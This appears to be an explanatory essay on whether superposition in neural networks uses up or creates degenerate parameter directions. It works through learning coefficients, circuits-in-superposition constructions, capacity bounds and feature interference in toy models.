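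The effects of several connections add up. Two connections of strength 0.1 remove as many degenerate directions as one of strength 1, if the constraints they impose are independent and each connection would remove the same number at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues expect complete independence to be rare and offer the result as a rough starting guess.

The formula is also less reliable when there are many connections. Under the formula, each connection can raise the loss by ε, but the limit applies to the total. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula implies that a hundred connections of strength 0.01 use up no degenerate directions. Yet if all hundred mediating variables change by 1, the loss rises by about 100ε. Features in superposition often have many small overlaps, so the formula may underestimate how many degenerate directions packing uses up.

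### From weak interactions to rare ones

The formula describes a connection that matters on every input. Suppose instead that an interaction of strength w matters only when two features are both active, which happens with probability q. Its average contribution to the loss is then about w²q instead of w². Making the same substitution in the formula gives

1 − log(w²q) / log ε

again with a minimum of zero. This extension is not in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper, and it inherits all the assumptions of the original formula. The table shows the fraction at ε = 10⁻⁴.

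| Interaction strength w | Always co-active (q = 1) | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making co-activation a hundred times rarer has the same effect as making the interaction ten times weaker. A full-strength interaction that matters on one input in a thousand removes only a quarter of the degeneracy it would remove if it mattered on every input.

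Research on how networks store features supports weighting interactions in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, includes an informal proposition that sparse features can share dimensions. It explains that rare features can have similar directions because they are rarely active at the same time. Shi and colleagues likewise describe the interference between sparse features as rare and small. However, both works address how accurately a network can recover its features, not how far its parameters can move. The extension also assumes that an active feature causes no error in the output for an inactive one, which is not always true.

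Rarity alone does not make q small. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, then q is 0.0001, and even a full-strength interaction between them adds nothing at ε = 10⁻⁴. If the same two features always occur together, q is 0.01 and the interaction adds half.

Sparsity also loosens the constraints that a feature places on its own weights. For a feature that is active with probability p, an error in those weights adds to the average loss in proportion to p. An interaction between two independent features of this kind adds in proportion to p². With p = 0.01, the formula gives the following fractions for full-strength effects:

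| Loss scale ε | Constraint from the feature itself | Constraint from an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The argument works best at loss scales between p² and p, where features affect the loss noticeably but their interactions do not. At coarser scales, a network could lose a feature without a noticeable rise in loss. At finer scales, the interactions begin to matter. As ε approaches zero, the fraction approaches 1 for any interaction that ever occurs, so in the limit that defines λ, the argument holds only for features that never co-occur.

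### Whether sparse features behave like modules

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily simulate larger, much sparser ones, which is one reason to think of sparse features as modules. In the larger network, each feature could have its own neurons, and features that seldom occur together would be almost separate. But the larger network is hypothetical, and the free directions in question are in the smaller network's parameter space.

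In the smaller network, features in superposition have connections that the larger network would not need. According to a preliminary note in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series from the AI company Anthropic, when two neighbouring layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too, which produces "interference weights". In the pentagon, for example, a neuron in the next layer that responds to one of the five features with a weight of 1 also responds to each of that feature's two neighbours with a weight of 0.31, because their directions overlap.

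Packing therefore tends to make w nonzero, so the argument depends on q being small. In the first table, the value in the row for 0.31 falls from 0.75 when the features are always co-active to zero when they are co-active on one input in a thousand.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the parameters serving different features can be separated. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, trained the toy model with five features and two dimensions on inputs with few active features. For each input, they calculated a gradient showing how changing the parameters would move the network's output towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then searched for five directions in parameter space such that a few were enough to reconstruct any one of these gradients.

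The five directions Chrisman and colleagues found matched the five features. Moving the parameters along one of them mainly changed the output on inputs where the corresponding feature was active, with a small effect on inputs whose features interfered with it. Moving far enough completely stopped the network from processing that feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they relate to interference between features that are active on the same input.

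However, the toy model is an easy case. Chrisman and colleagues note that its features overlap in activation space but its circuits share no parameters, since each weight matters to only one feature. They consider it highly unlikely that circuits in real networks are this separate, and they built a second toy model to study circuits that do share parameters. This model has to output linear combinations of its inputs. Its reconstruction error was lower than the first model's, which they attribute to its larger number of dimensions, since these leave more room for directions that barely interfere.

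Shared parameters are a problem for the modularity argument. Bushnaq and colleagues assign every activation direction to one module or the other, so each parameter belongs either to a module or to the connections between modules. In the network that computes the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons, each neuron is used for 10 to 12 features, so its weights don't belong to any single feature. Learning coefficients add when the parts have separate variables, but it is only a conjecture that they still add for circuits that share neurons in this way.

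Chrisman and colleagues also hypothesise that large networks have degeneracies on subsets of the data beyond those they have on the data as a whole. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) build on a similar idea by splitting a network's parameters into components so that each input needs as few of them as possible. But a direction that is free on most inputs is not necessarily free overall. A change that raises the squared error by 1 on one input in a thousand raises the average by 0.001, which is ten times the limit when ε is 10⁻⁴. Degeneracy on subsets of the data is evidence that features use separable parts of the parameter space, but it does not by itself lower the effective parameter count.

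The tools that came out of the modularity argument do not yet handle superposition. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* introduces a method for finding modules in trained networks. The method describes each layer with no more directions than the layer has dimensions. The team deliberately left out superposition to start from the simplest version of the theory. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a more general method might need more directions than dimensions, which could connect their framework to superposition.

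A reader commenting on Apollo Research's post sees a tension between singular learning theory and superposition. Singular learning theory implies that a network effectively uses fewer directions in parameter space than it has, while superposition implies that it uses more directions in activation space than it has. The reader considers the two logically consistent, but says that if both hold, the network's relationship to its data would have to be quite special and potentially fragile.

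Rare co-activation would be a relationship of this kind, and the extended formula gives an idea of how fragile it is. If two features co-occur on one input in 10,000 and interact at full strength, their interaction removes no degeneracy at ε = 10⁻⁴. If the data change so that the features co-occur on one input in 100, the interaction removes half as much degeneracy as a constant interaction would, even though the weights are the same.

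### Preserving free directions without creating them

Even if every assumption in the argument holds, it does not follow that superposition increases degeneracy. When two modules do not interact, their total number of free directions is the sum of the numbers each has separately. Packing the modules into shared neurons could at best preserve that total, and rare co-activation provides no way to exceed it.

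The exact counts for the toy model's polygons are a useful check on the extended formula. Features never co-activate there, so the formula predicts that interactions between them remove no degeneracy at any loss scale. But each additional feature fixes three parameters, and one of these is an angle between neighbouring features, so features can constrain one another without ever occurring together. The other two, the feature's own length and bias, would be fixed even if the feature had no neighbours.

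## The argument that cost depends on what is computed, not on how it is packed

The first two arguments are about what happens when features share space. A third starts from operations, the steps by which a network turns some features into others. Each independent operation needs parameters to specify it, whether or not it shares neurons with other operations. On this view, the number of free directions a network uses up depends on what it computes, and packing the computation into fewer neurons makes little difference.

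*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post from Apollo Research, sums up this view with the slogan "There is no superposition in parameter space". The Apollo team tentatively concludes from a mathematical construction that a network cannot carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters, even though a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. They warn that real networks probably work differently from the construction.

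The argument is compatible with "weight superposition", a term from Olah, Turner and Conerly's *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). If two neighbouring layers each store five features in two dimensions, there are 25 possible connections from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next, but only four weights. Those four weights determine the strengths of all 25 connections, so the network cannot set the strengths independently.

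Lucius Bushnaq has guessed from this that if the circuits in a network do not interact, the network's learning coefficient, which measures degeneracy, might roughly equal the sum of the circuits' learning coefficients. Nobody has proved this.

The conjecture is partly consistent with both of the other views. Suppose a network contains 100 circuits, each with 16 weights, and the loss fixes 10 of the 16. The effective parameter count is then 1,000, and each additional circuit raises it by 10, however tightly the circuits are packed. But each circuit also keeps the six free directions it would have on its own, even if it shares all its neurons with other circuits.

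### Compressing many circuits into one network

The calculations in the 2024 post contained a mistake, because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in June 2025. It combines T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into one network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits must share neurons. On any input, at most z circuits are active, and the neurons of an inactive circuit should all output zero.

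The construction copies the value of each circuit neuron across a group of S neurons in the large network. Groups from different circuits share at most one neuron. To compute one layer of a circuit, the large network averages the copies to recover the circuit's values, multiplies them by the circuit's weights and writes the results to new groups in the next layer. If another active circuit disturbs one copy, the average shifts by only about 1/S of the disturbance. A single weight matrix performs these steps for every circuit at once, because it is the sum of one matrix per circuit.

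Errors that leak between circuits limit how many the network can hold. For even the worst errors to stay smaller than the signal, the number of circuits can be at most about

T_max ≈ D² / (z²d²)

apart from logarithmic factors. This matches a parameter budget. One layer of a circuit has d² weights, so T circuits have Td² per layer, while the large network has D². When only one circuit is active at a time, the formula implies that the circuits' weights cannot greatly outnumber the weights of the network that holds them. Doubling D quadruples both the number of weights and the number of circuits that fit, whereas it roughly squares the number of features that a layer can merely store.

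The budget is exact only for z = 1. With ten circuits active at once, the number that fit falls by a factor of 100, although specifying each circuit takes as much information as before. So in this construction, the number of circuits that fit does depend on how often they are active together. A better construction might reduce that dependence, but the Apollo team doubts that any could hold circuits with more total parameters than the large network has.

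Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the construction in *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025) by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer, and each circuit used four neurons per layer to rotate a two-dimensional vector several times. If every circuit had its own neurons, the network could hold 250 circuits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives an estimate of 62,500.

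They embedded 557 circuits. With one circuit active at a time, the average error stayed below that of a trivial guess for four of the five rotations, but at least one circuit failed to beat the guess on each of the last three. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. They report that even about 500 circuits were hard to fit and that many more would be very difficult. At this width, noise limits how many circuits fit long before the parameters run out, since the 557 circuits together have 8,912 weights per layer, less than 1% of the million in a layer of the large network.

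### Whether the circuits' costs add up

The same network is a useful test of the additive conjecture. Its weight matrix is the sum of contributions from the circuits, so each circuit has its own directions in parameter space. If moving along one circuit's directions changes only that circuit's output, the circuits' learning coefficients add exactly, as they do for separate modules.

However, the circuits have at most 8,912 directions of their own per layer, which leaves more than 991,000 other directions. The conjecture holds only if nearly all of these others are free.

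The redundancy gives some reason to expect that they are. With six copies of each circuit neuron, 36 weights in the large network implement one circuit weight. Suppose that only one circuit is active and that the copies in each group are all on or all off. The circuit's output then depends only on the sum of the 36 weights, so 35 of their 36 directions are free. Weights that lead to neurons outside the active circuit can also change slightly without affecting the output, because negative biases keep those neurons off. Taking one layer at a time, the loss therefore constrains at most 8,912 directions, which agrees with the conjecture.

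Co-activation adds constraints, because when two circuits are active on the same input, the weights leading from one circuit's neurons to the other's affect the output. Each circuit has four values per layer, so one circuit's influence on another involves up to 16 quantities. With about 310,000 ordered pairs of circuits, that makes nearly five million quantities. If the circuits in every pair are occasionally active together, there are more than enough constraints to fix all million weights, though rare co-activation would make many of the constraints weak.

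Linsefors and Bushnaq do not make this count, and it is too rough to settle the conjecture. For example, changing several layers at once could bring free directions into conflict. But the count suggests that the conjecture is plausible for circuits that never occur together, and that for other circuits it can hold only above some loss scale. Packing therefore matters to the third argument too, because circuits that used separate neurons and had no connections to each other would not impose these extra constraints.

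### Counting the functions a network could compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit that does not depend on any particular construction. They consider an architecture that can compute any function in some family, depending on its parameters. Different functions need different parameter settings, so if the family contains K functions, specifying one takes at least log₂ K bits for almost every choice.

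One of their families consists of all reorderings of m′ features. There are m′! of them, and log₂(m′!) grows like m′ log m′. For 1,000 features, log₂(m′!) is about 8,529 bits. The same growth applies to networks that compute m′ logical ANDs, where each output can combine any two of the inputs.

Adler and Shavit convert bits to parameters by assuming that each parameter holds a constant number of bits. The architecture then needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. If it has a fixed number of layers with square weight matrices, it needs on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons per layer. For example, specifying an ordering of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that is about 2.3 million parameters, which fit in one square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide.

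Equivalently, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features of this kind. Their construction for ANDs comes close to this limit, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons when few inputs are active at once.

The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed fraction of the inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit restrict the family to functions that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of inputs. No network can then be within the allowed error of two of these functions, so each function still needs its own parameter setting. The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter, and it falls to the order of m′ bits if errors are also allowed.

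The limit on bits is the same whether the network uses superposition for its inputs, its outputs, both or neither. This supports the third argument, since the information needed to specify a computation does not depend on how the network arranges it.

The number of outputs is not always a good measure of that information. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to an architecture that can compute every function in the family, and that a particular function may need far fewer parameters. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every possible pair of m inputs with only about √m neurons, at a fixed accuracy and ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's formula does not apply here, because computing every pair leaves no choice of which pairs to compute. Applied to the roughly m²/2 outputs, the formula would give about m neurons.

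Regularities can similarly reduce the cost of storing knowledge. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that a language model need not have separate circuits for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Both lookups return the same answer, so they could share neurons as parts of one general lookup. Counting facts would then overestimate the number of independent operations.

### A network that is not full

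A capacity bound gives the most that a network could compute, and a network near that limit has little room for anything else. But the bound does not show that training brings a network near the limit, and the conjecture about degeneracy applies to every added circuit, including the first few.

A network can use much less than its available capacity, and the training objective affects how much it uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that when the network with 50 neurons and 100 features is trained on squared error instead of the fourth power of the error, it learns half of the features almost perfectly and ignores the rest.

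Bushnaq doubts that any large model comes close to one circuit per weight. This impression comes from early attempts to split the parameters of models such as GPT-2 Small, an older language model, into independent components. Those models rarely seemed to have even as many simple components as a layer has neurons.

Finding more operations inside a network would not necessarily prove that the network uses them. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues also showed that the ANDs of all input pairs can be approximately read from the activations of suitable random one-layer networks. A researcher could therefore recover thousands of ANDs from a network that was never trained to compute them. For the third argument, only operations that affect the output should count, because the behavioural loss does not depend on the others.

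Unused neurons do provide free directions. *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve. The rank of a parameter setting is the smallest number of hidden neurons needed to implement the same function. The paper shows that the settings of at most a given rank form a union of linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin.

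For example, a spare tanh neuron might have 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any values, which gives 100 free directions. The outgoing weight usually has to stay at zero, however, so even an idle neuron can constrain a parameter. If a ReLU neuron of the same size is off on every training input, small changes to any of its 101 weights leave the output the same, so all 101 directions are free. Spare capacity tends to produce degeneracy, but the number of free directions depends on how the network leaves the capacity unused.

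### Why bits are not dimensions

The step from information to degeneracy has another gap. Adler and Shavit count the total number of bits, whereas λ is only the number added each time ε halves. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, relates the two through volume. Specifying a region of parameter space takes as many bits as the negative logarithm of the region's share of the whole space. If that share is approximately Cε^λ, leaving out the logarithmic factor in the volume formula, the number of bits is

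λ · log₂(1/ε) − log₂ C

The constant term can be large even when λ is small, and a bound on the total number of bits does not determine how those bits are divided among the terms.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a version of this relation for data compression. They encode a dataset in two parts, first a parameter setting and then the data as predicted by that setting. If the model can represent the true source of the data exactly, there is a code whose extra length, compared with the best code for someone who knows the source, is

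λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

where n is the number of data points and m is the multiplicity. The description lengthens because more data make it worthwhile to specify the parameters more precisely.

Reordering 1,000 features shows how much a count in bits can differ from a count in dimensions. A plain linear layer can do the reordering with a million weights, each equal to 0 or 1. If the features vary independently, any small change to any weight alters the output on some inputs, so the loss constrains all million weights. The effective parameter count is therefore 1,000,000 for every order, including the original one.

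A second machine could have a single adjustable number whose first 8,529 or so binary digits encode the order. Later digits have no effect, so a typical setting can change slightly without altering the function, and the effective parameter count is zero. Both machines can implement any of the 1000! orders, and choosing one takes about 8,529 bits in either machine. An ordinary network could not use a weight with such precision, but the example shows that a lower bound on bits does not by itself imply a lower bound on λ.

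Adler and Shavit assume a constant number of bits per parameter, which rules out such a machine. This assumption makes the number of parameters a fair guide to how much information they can hold, but it does not determine how many of them the loss constrains.

Even parameters of limited precision can carry information through their positions. Musat (2026) shows that networks that apply the same weights repeatedly can encode a logarithmic number of bits per nonzero weight in the pattern of which weights are zero. If a network has one nonzero weight that can go in any of 1,024 places, its position carries 10 bits. Counting only nonzero weights, this network has one parameter. But if the other 1,023 weights must stay at zero for the function to remain the same, the loss constrains them too, and the effective parameter count could be as high as 1,024.

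In trained language models, bits and learning coefficients are more closely related than these examples might suggest. Urdshals and colleagues compressed models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at various stages of training. Models with higher estimates of λ were generally harder to compress without raising the loss beyond a set tolerance. When they compressed models by storing weights with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. Compressibility is therefore a useful check on estimates of λ, whose true values are unknown for models of this size. But the experiments did not vary superposition, so they do not show whether packing a given computation into fewer neurons would change either quantity.

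## What superposition is being compared with

Whether superposition uses up or creates degenerate directions depends on what a network with superposition is compared with. One alternative is a network of the same size that ignores some of the features. Another represents the same features but gives each its own neuron. A third is any network with the same loss. The same network with superposition can look more degenerate than one of these alternatives but not another.

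### One more feature at the same width

Research on why superposition occurs usually holds the width fixed. Shi and colleagues, for example, define the benefit of superposition as the reduction in error compared with the best arrangement of perpendicular feature directions in the same number of dimensions. Since r dimensions can hold at most r perpendicular directions, the alternative to superposition is to leave features out.

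In this comparison, each added feature uses up three free directions in the toy model's larger polygons. Those solutions are all already in superposition, but a smaller version of the model shows what happens when superposition begins. It has two features, one hidden dimension and four parameters (two weights and two biases), and exactly one feature is active on each input.

Suppose the network stores feature 1 with a weight of 1 and a bias of zero. It ignores feature 2, which has a weight of zero and a negative bias that keeps its output at zero. The behavioural loss then fixes only the first weight and the first bias. The second bias can vary, and the second weight can become slightly negative, because the ReLU removes the resulting negative contribution to the first output. A network with weights 1 and −1 and biases of zero stores both features and reproduces every input exactly. The loss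 now fixes all four parameters, so storing the second feature uses up two free directions.

The first network could instead output feature 2's average value, here 1/4, as in the 5⁺ solution. The loss then already fixes all four parameters, so storing the feature uses up no degenerate directions.

### The same features in fewer neurons

This comparison keeps the features and network size fixed and assumes that packing leaves some neurons unused. A ReLU neuron with *a* incoming weights, a bias and *b* outgoing weights has *a* + *b* + 1 parameters. If it is active on some inputs, and no other neuron is active on exactly the same inputs, the loss usually constrains *a* + *b* directions, and the only free one is the rescaling of its incoming and outgoing weights.

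Aoyagi (2025) derives learning coefficients for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. The coefficient is a sum over groups of neurons, and an active neuron in a group of its own contributes (a + b)/2, which agrees with this count. Aoyagi drops neurons that output zero on every input and still do after small changes to their parameters. All a + b + 1 parameters of such a neuron are locally free. With a = b = 100, it has 201 free directions, compared with one for an active neuron in a group of its own.

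The gain is only 100 if the unused neuron still switches on, because its outgoing weights then usually have to stay at zero.

Both comparisons can use the layer that computes the ReLU of 100 sparse features. The table gives direct counts for idealised versions of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's two solutions (one feature per neuron, and shared neurons) and for a layer twice as wide. Each neuron has 100 incoming weights, 100 outgoing weights and a bias, although the original network has no biases.

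| Layer | Features computed | Parameters | Effective parameter count | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons, one feature each | 50 | 10,050 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 50 shared neurons | 100 | 10,050 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 neurons, one feature each | 100 | 20,100 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 50 shared neurons and 50 always off | 100 | 20,100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

With 50 neurons, computing twice as many features uses up no free directions, unlike in the toy model. With 100 neurons, packing the features into half of them frees 10,000 directions. The shared solution is the same in both cases, and only the alternative it is compared with differs.

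The table also shows why the effective parameter count is a better measure than the number of free directions for comparing networks of different sizes. Adding 50 idle neurons to the shared solution adds 10,050 free directions without changing its effective parameter count.

Superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons a computation needs. Computing the AND of every pair of 100 inputs takes 4,950 neurons if each pair has its own neuron. *Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) describes a construction that needs far fewer when few inputs are active at once, because each neuron detects whether at least two inputs in some subset are active.

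But packing creates these free directions only if the spare neurons stay idle. If the network uses them to compute more features or to reduce errors, the directions disappear. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's packed network, for example, no neuron is idle.

### Zeros that have to stay at zero

Fifty neurons serving one feature each constrain as many parameters as 50 neurons serving about eleven each. This may seem odd, because most of the weights in the one-feature solution are zero, and one might expect zero weights to be unconstrained.

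Whether the loss constrains a weight does not depend on the weight's current value, so a weight of zero can be as tightly constrained as any other. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a weight's gradient is an activation times a sensitivity, neither of which involves the weight itself.

For example, suppose a neuron computes the ReLU of one feature and sends it to the matching output with a weight of 1. The feature is active on 2% of inputs, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Changing the weight to 1 + δ raises the behavioural loss by δ²/300. The neuron's weights to all other outputs are zero, and changing any one of them to δ also raises the loss by δ²/300, because it adds the same signal to an output that should not receive it.

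In the layer with 100 neurons serving one feature each, 19,900 of the 20,000 constraints hold a weight or bias at zero. Each of the other 100 fixes the product of one neuron's two nonzero weights. When features share a neuron, many of these zeros become nonzero values, but the loss fixes those too, so packing need not use up more directions within the neurons that remain active.

An exception arises when a ReLU makes the constraint one-sided. Suppose features are never negative and never occur together, and a neuron represents feature 1. If its incoming weight from feature 2 rises above zero, the neuron switches on when feature 2 appears, and the output changes. The neuron stays off if the weight falls below zero, so the output doesn't change. The permitted values run from a fixed negative number to about √ε, so the range barely shrinks as ε falls. The weight therefore counts as free in the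 learning coefficient λ, even though it can move in only one direction.

If the neuron has 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, 99 of the incoming weights are free in this way. Its effective parameter count is then 101 instead of 200, and leaving it permanently off would free 101 directions instead of 200. If the features sometimes occur together, the exception no longer applies, because a negative weight from feature 2 lowers the neuron's response to feature 1 whenever both are active.

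Negative inputs also remove the exception. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's packed network, the weights from features that a neuron does not serve average about −0.02. The ReLU blocks the effect of these weights when the feature is positive, but a negative feature multiplied by a negative weight gives a small positive activation, so the loss constrains these weights from both sides.

Chen and colleagues describe a larger set of one-sided constraints in the toy model. In some variants of the square, large negative biases keep the outputs for two neighbouring corners at zero. A short unused column of W can then point anywhere in a quarter of the plane, because its overlaps with the two remaining features are never positive there. Both of its coordinates count as free in this region, which the ordinary square lacks.

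### Unused dimensions in a linear network

Exact formulas also show that an unused dimension may add little degeneracy. One example is a network with six inputs, six hidden units and six outputs, with no ReLU or biases. It has 72 weights in two matrices, and its output depends only on their product. The rank of the product is the number of independent input dimensions that reach the output.

If the rank is 6, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 18, so the effective parameter count is 36, the number of entries in the product. The other 36 directions are free. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of linear hidden units. A 6 × 6 mixing matrix has 36 entries, one for each free direction. A layer of six ReLU neurons generally has only six such directions, one rescaling per neuron.

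If the rank is 2, the formula gives λ = 16 and an effective parameter count of 32. Four hidden dimensions are no longer needed, yet the gain is only four directions, because the product still has to stay the same. Even a network whose output is always zero has λ = 13.5. It does nothing, but the loss still effectively pins 27 of its parameters. (Giving both layers biases would raise every one of these values of λ by 3.)

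The value of 16 applies only if neither matrix has full rank. If the first matrix is invertible, any change to the product can be made by changing the second matrix alone, so λ is still 18. One way to reach 16 is for each matrix to have rank 4. The first then writes to two hidden dimensions that the second maps to zero, and the second reads from two that are always zero. Parameter settings that compute the same function can therefore differ in degeneracy, and Aoyagi's value is the lowest λ among them. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) relies on this when it uses the coefficient at an ordinary point of the solution set as an upper bound on the model's learning coefficient.

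This example illustrates unused dimensions but not superposition, because the network never represents more features than it has dimensions. The rank-6 map can keep all six inputs distinct, while the rank-2 map discards four dimensions of information. The rank-2 map is more degenerate, but it has a higher loss if the task needs all six inputs.

### Solutions with equal loss

The same difficulty affects most comparisons between packed and unpacked networks. It disappears when packing causes no error, as in the toy model with two features, two hidden dimensions and exactly one active feature per input. With unit-length feature directions and zero biases, the network makes no error whenever the angle between the two directions is at least 90°. Each feature has its own dimension at 90°, while at 180° both features lie on one line and the second dimension is unused.

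These two solutions compute the same function and have the same effective parameter count, so packing neither uses up nor creates free directions here. The loss fixes the two lengths and the two biases, which leaves two of the six parameters free: the rotation of the whole arrangement and the angle between the features. At exactly 90° the angle can only widen, but this one-sided constraint does not affect λ.

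Larger networks can also pack circuits without error. *Block structured computation in superposition* gives a construction for packing many small circuits when exactly one is active on each input. A network about 1,260 neurons wide can compute 62,500 circuits exactly, each with four neurons per layer. Giving every circuit its own neurons would take 250,000 neurons per layer. The packed network also needs two more layers than the unpacked one.

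Packing usually causes errors when circuits or features can occur together. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which presents Linsefors and Bushnaq's corrected construction, traces most of the error to active circuits leaking into inactive ones. The leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer, so the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards. A single-layer test can therefore make packed and unpacked networks look more alike than they would with more layers.

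Some errors cannot be corrected by any later computation. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart. When only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, they cancel and the hidden layer is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no computation that uses only this layer can distinguish the two cases.

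In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's packed network, interference changes the output even when only one feature is active. The output is systematically too small, because shrinking it also limits leakage into the outputs of inactive features. A layer with 100 neurons, one per feature, could perform the same task exactly.

A Bayesian learner weighs this loss of accuracy against the gain in degeneracy. Suppose that the layer with 50 shared neurons and 50 idle ones has a loss 0.01 higher than the layer with one feature per neuron, and that the training loss gives the same parameter counts as the behavioural loss. Its λ is lower by 5,000. Ignoring constant terms, the learner prefers packing as long as

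0.01 n < 5,000 log n

which holds up to about 7.9 million data points. Beyond that, the more accurate and less degenerate solution wins. The figure of 0.01 is only an illustration, but it shows that a more degenerate packed solution need not be the one that a learner chooses.

### What behavioural loss can and cannot repair

Behavioural loss solves part of the problem because it lets a network have an effective parameter count without being at a minimum of the training loss. In the two-feature example, suppose the features are now active together with a small probability q, and their strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The arrangement at 90° is still exact. At 180°, the features partly or wholly cancel when they occur together, giving an average squared error of q/3. Narrowing the angle reduces this error, so the packed arrangement is no longer a minimum of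 the training loss and has no learning coefficient for that loss.

Its behavioural loss still gives an effective parameter count. At 90°, the loss now also constrains the angle, which raises the count to 5. At 180°, a small change in the angle has only a second-order effect on the overlap, so the loss rises with the fourth power of that change. The angle therefore counts as half a parameter, for a total of 4.5. By this measure, the packed network is slightly more degenerate.

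But the two counts now describe different functions. One is the number of parameters needed to preserve correct outputs, and the other is the number needed to preserve outputs that include interference. The half-parameter difference could come from the packing or from the change in function, and behavioural loss cannot separate these two effects.

Using the 90° network as the reference for both does not fully solve this. The packed network then has a behavioural loss of q/3, so the two count as the same function only at loss scales above q/3. If q is 0.001, this means treating a squared error of about 0.00033 as negligible. As the loss scale approaches zero, the packed network is excluded from the comparison.

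## Whether features that rarely occur together still interact

The modularity argument makes an assumption common in work on superposition, that two features barely affect each other if they are rarely active on the same input. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". A network can reuse the same dimensions for both because the two topics almost never appear together. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), the effective interference between two features depends on how much their directions overlap and on how often and how strongly they are active together. By this measure, features that are never active together do not interfere, however much their directions overlap.

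The toy model has to produce an output for every feature on every input, including features that are absent. When one feature is active, part of its signal can reach an output that should be zero. This leakage requires only one active feature, so making co-activation rarer does not remove it.

### Leakage and disturbance

Suppose the toy model stores two features with columns of length 1, an overlap of 0.3 and biases of zero. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, with a strength x spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only the second feature is active, the first output should be zero but is 0.3x, which gives an average squared error of 0.03. If both are active, each adds 0.3 times its own strength to the other's output.

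Exactly one of the features is active on 1.98% of inputs, so leakage adds about 0.0006 to the loss. Both are active on only 0.01% of inputs, so disturbance adds about 0.000006. Leakage adds 99 times as much to the loss as disturbance here. The ratio increases as features become rarer, because leakage is proportional to their frequency and disturbance is proportional to the square of that frequency.

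The formula that extends Bushnaq and colleagues' interaction strengths to rare interactions implied that, for two independent features each active on 1% of inputs, even a full-strength interaction removes no degeneracy at ε = 10⁻⁴. If the interaction is a leak, the relevant frequency is about 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and the formula gives one half.

The assumption holds better for features with negative overlap, because the ReLU removes the leak and leaves only the disturbance. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), co-activation can also help, because networks can arrange correlated features so that their interference reinforces the signal. But for sparse, weakly correlated features, interference acts as noise that a nonlinearity has to filter out.

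### One active feature at a time

Leakage is easiest to study when disturbance is impossible, and many sparse inputs come close to this case. The post *alternative models of superposition* considers five features that are each active 5% of the time. Exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and more than one on only about 2%. Chen and colleagues study the limiting case, in which every input has exactly one active feature.

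Their loss still contains the overlaps between features. If feature j is active with strength x, the output for an inactive feature i is

ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the overlap between the two columns and bᵢ is the bias of the inactive feature. Any positive value is an error. When bᵢ is zero or negative and the overlap is larger than −bᵢ, the average squared error over all strengths x is

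(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ)³ / (3 Wᵢ·Wⱼ)

When the overlap is at most −bᵢ, the output is zero for every x, and so is the error. For example, with an overlap of 0.3, a bias of −0.2 reduces the error from 0.03 to about 0.001, and a bias of −0.3 removes it.

Below the threshold, the features can move without affecting each other. Two columns of length 1 with biases of −0.1 do not leak as long as the angle between them is at least about 84°, so the angle can vary over a wide range without changing any output. The pentagon's unused sixth column is free to move for the same reason. Above the threshold, any change in the angle changes the size of the leak, so the loss fixes the angle.

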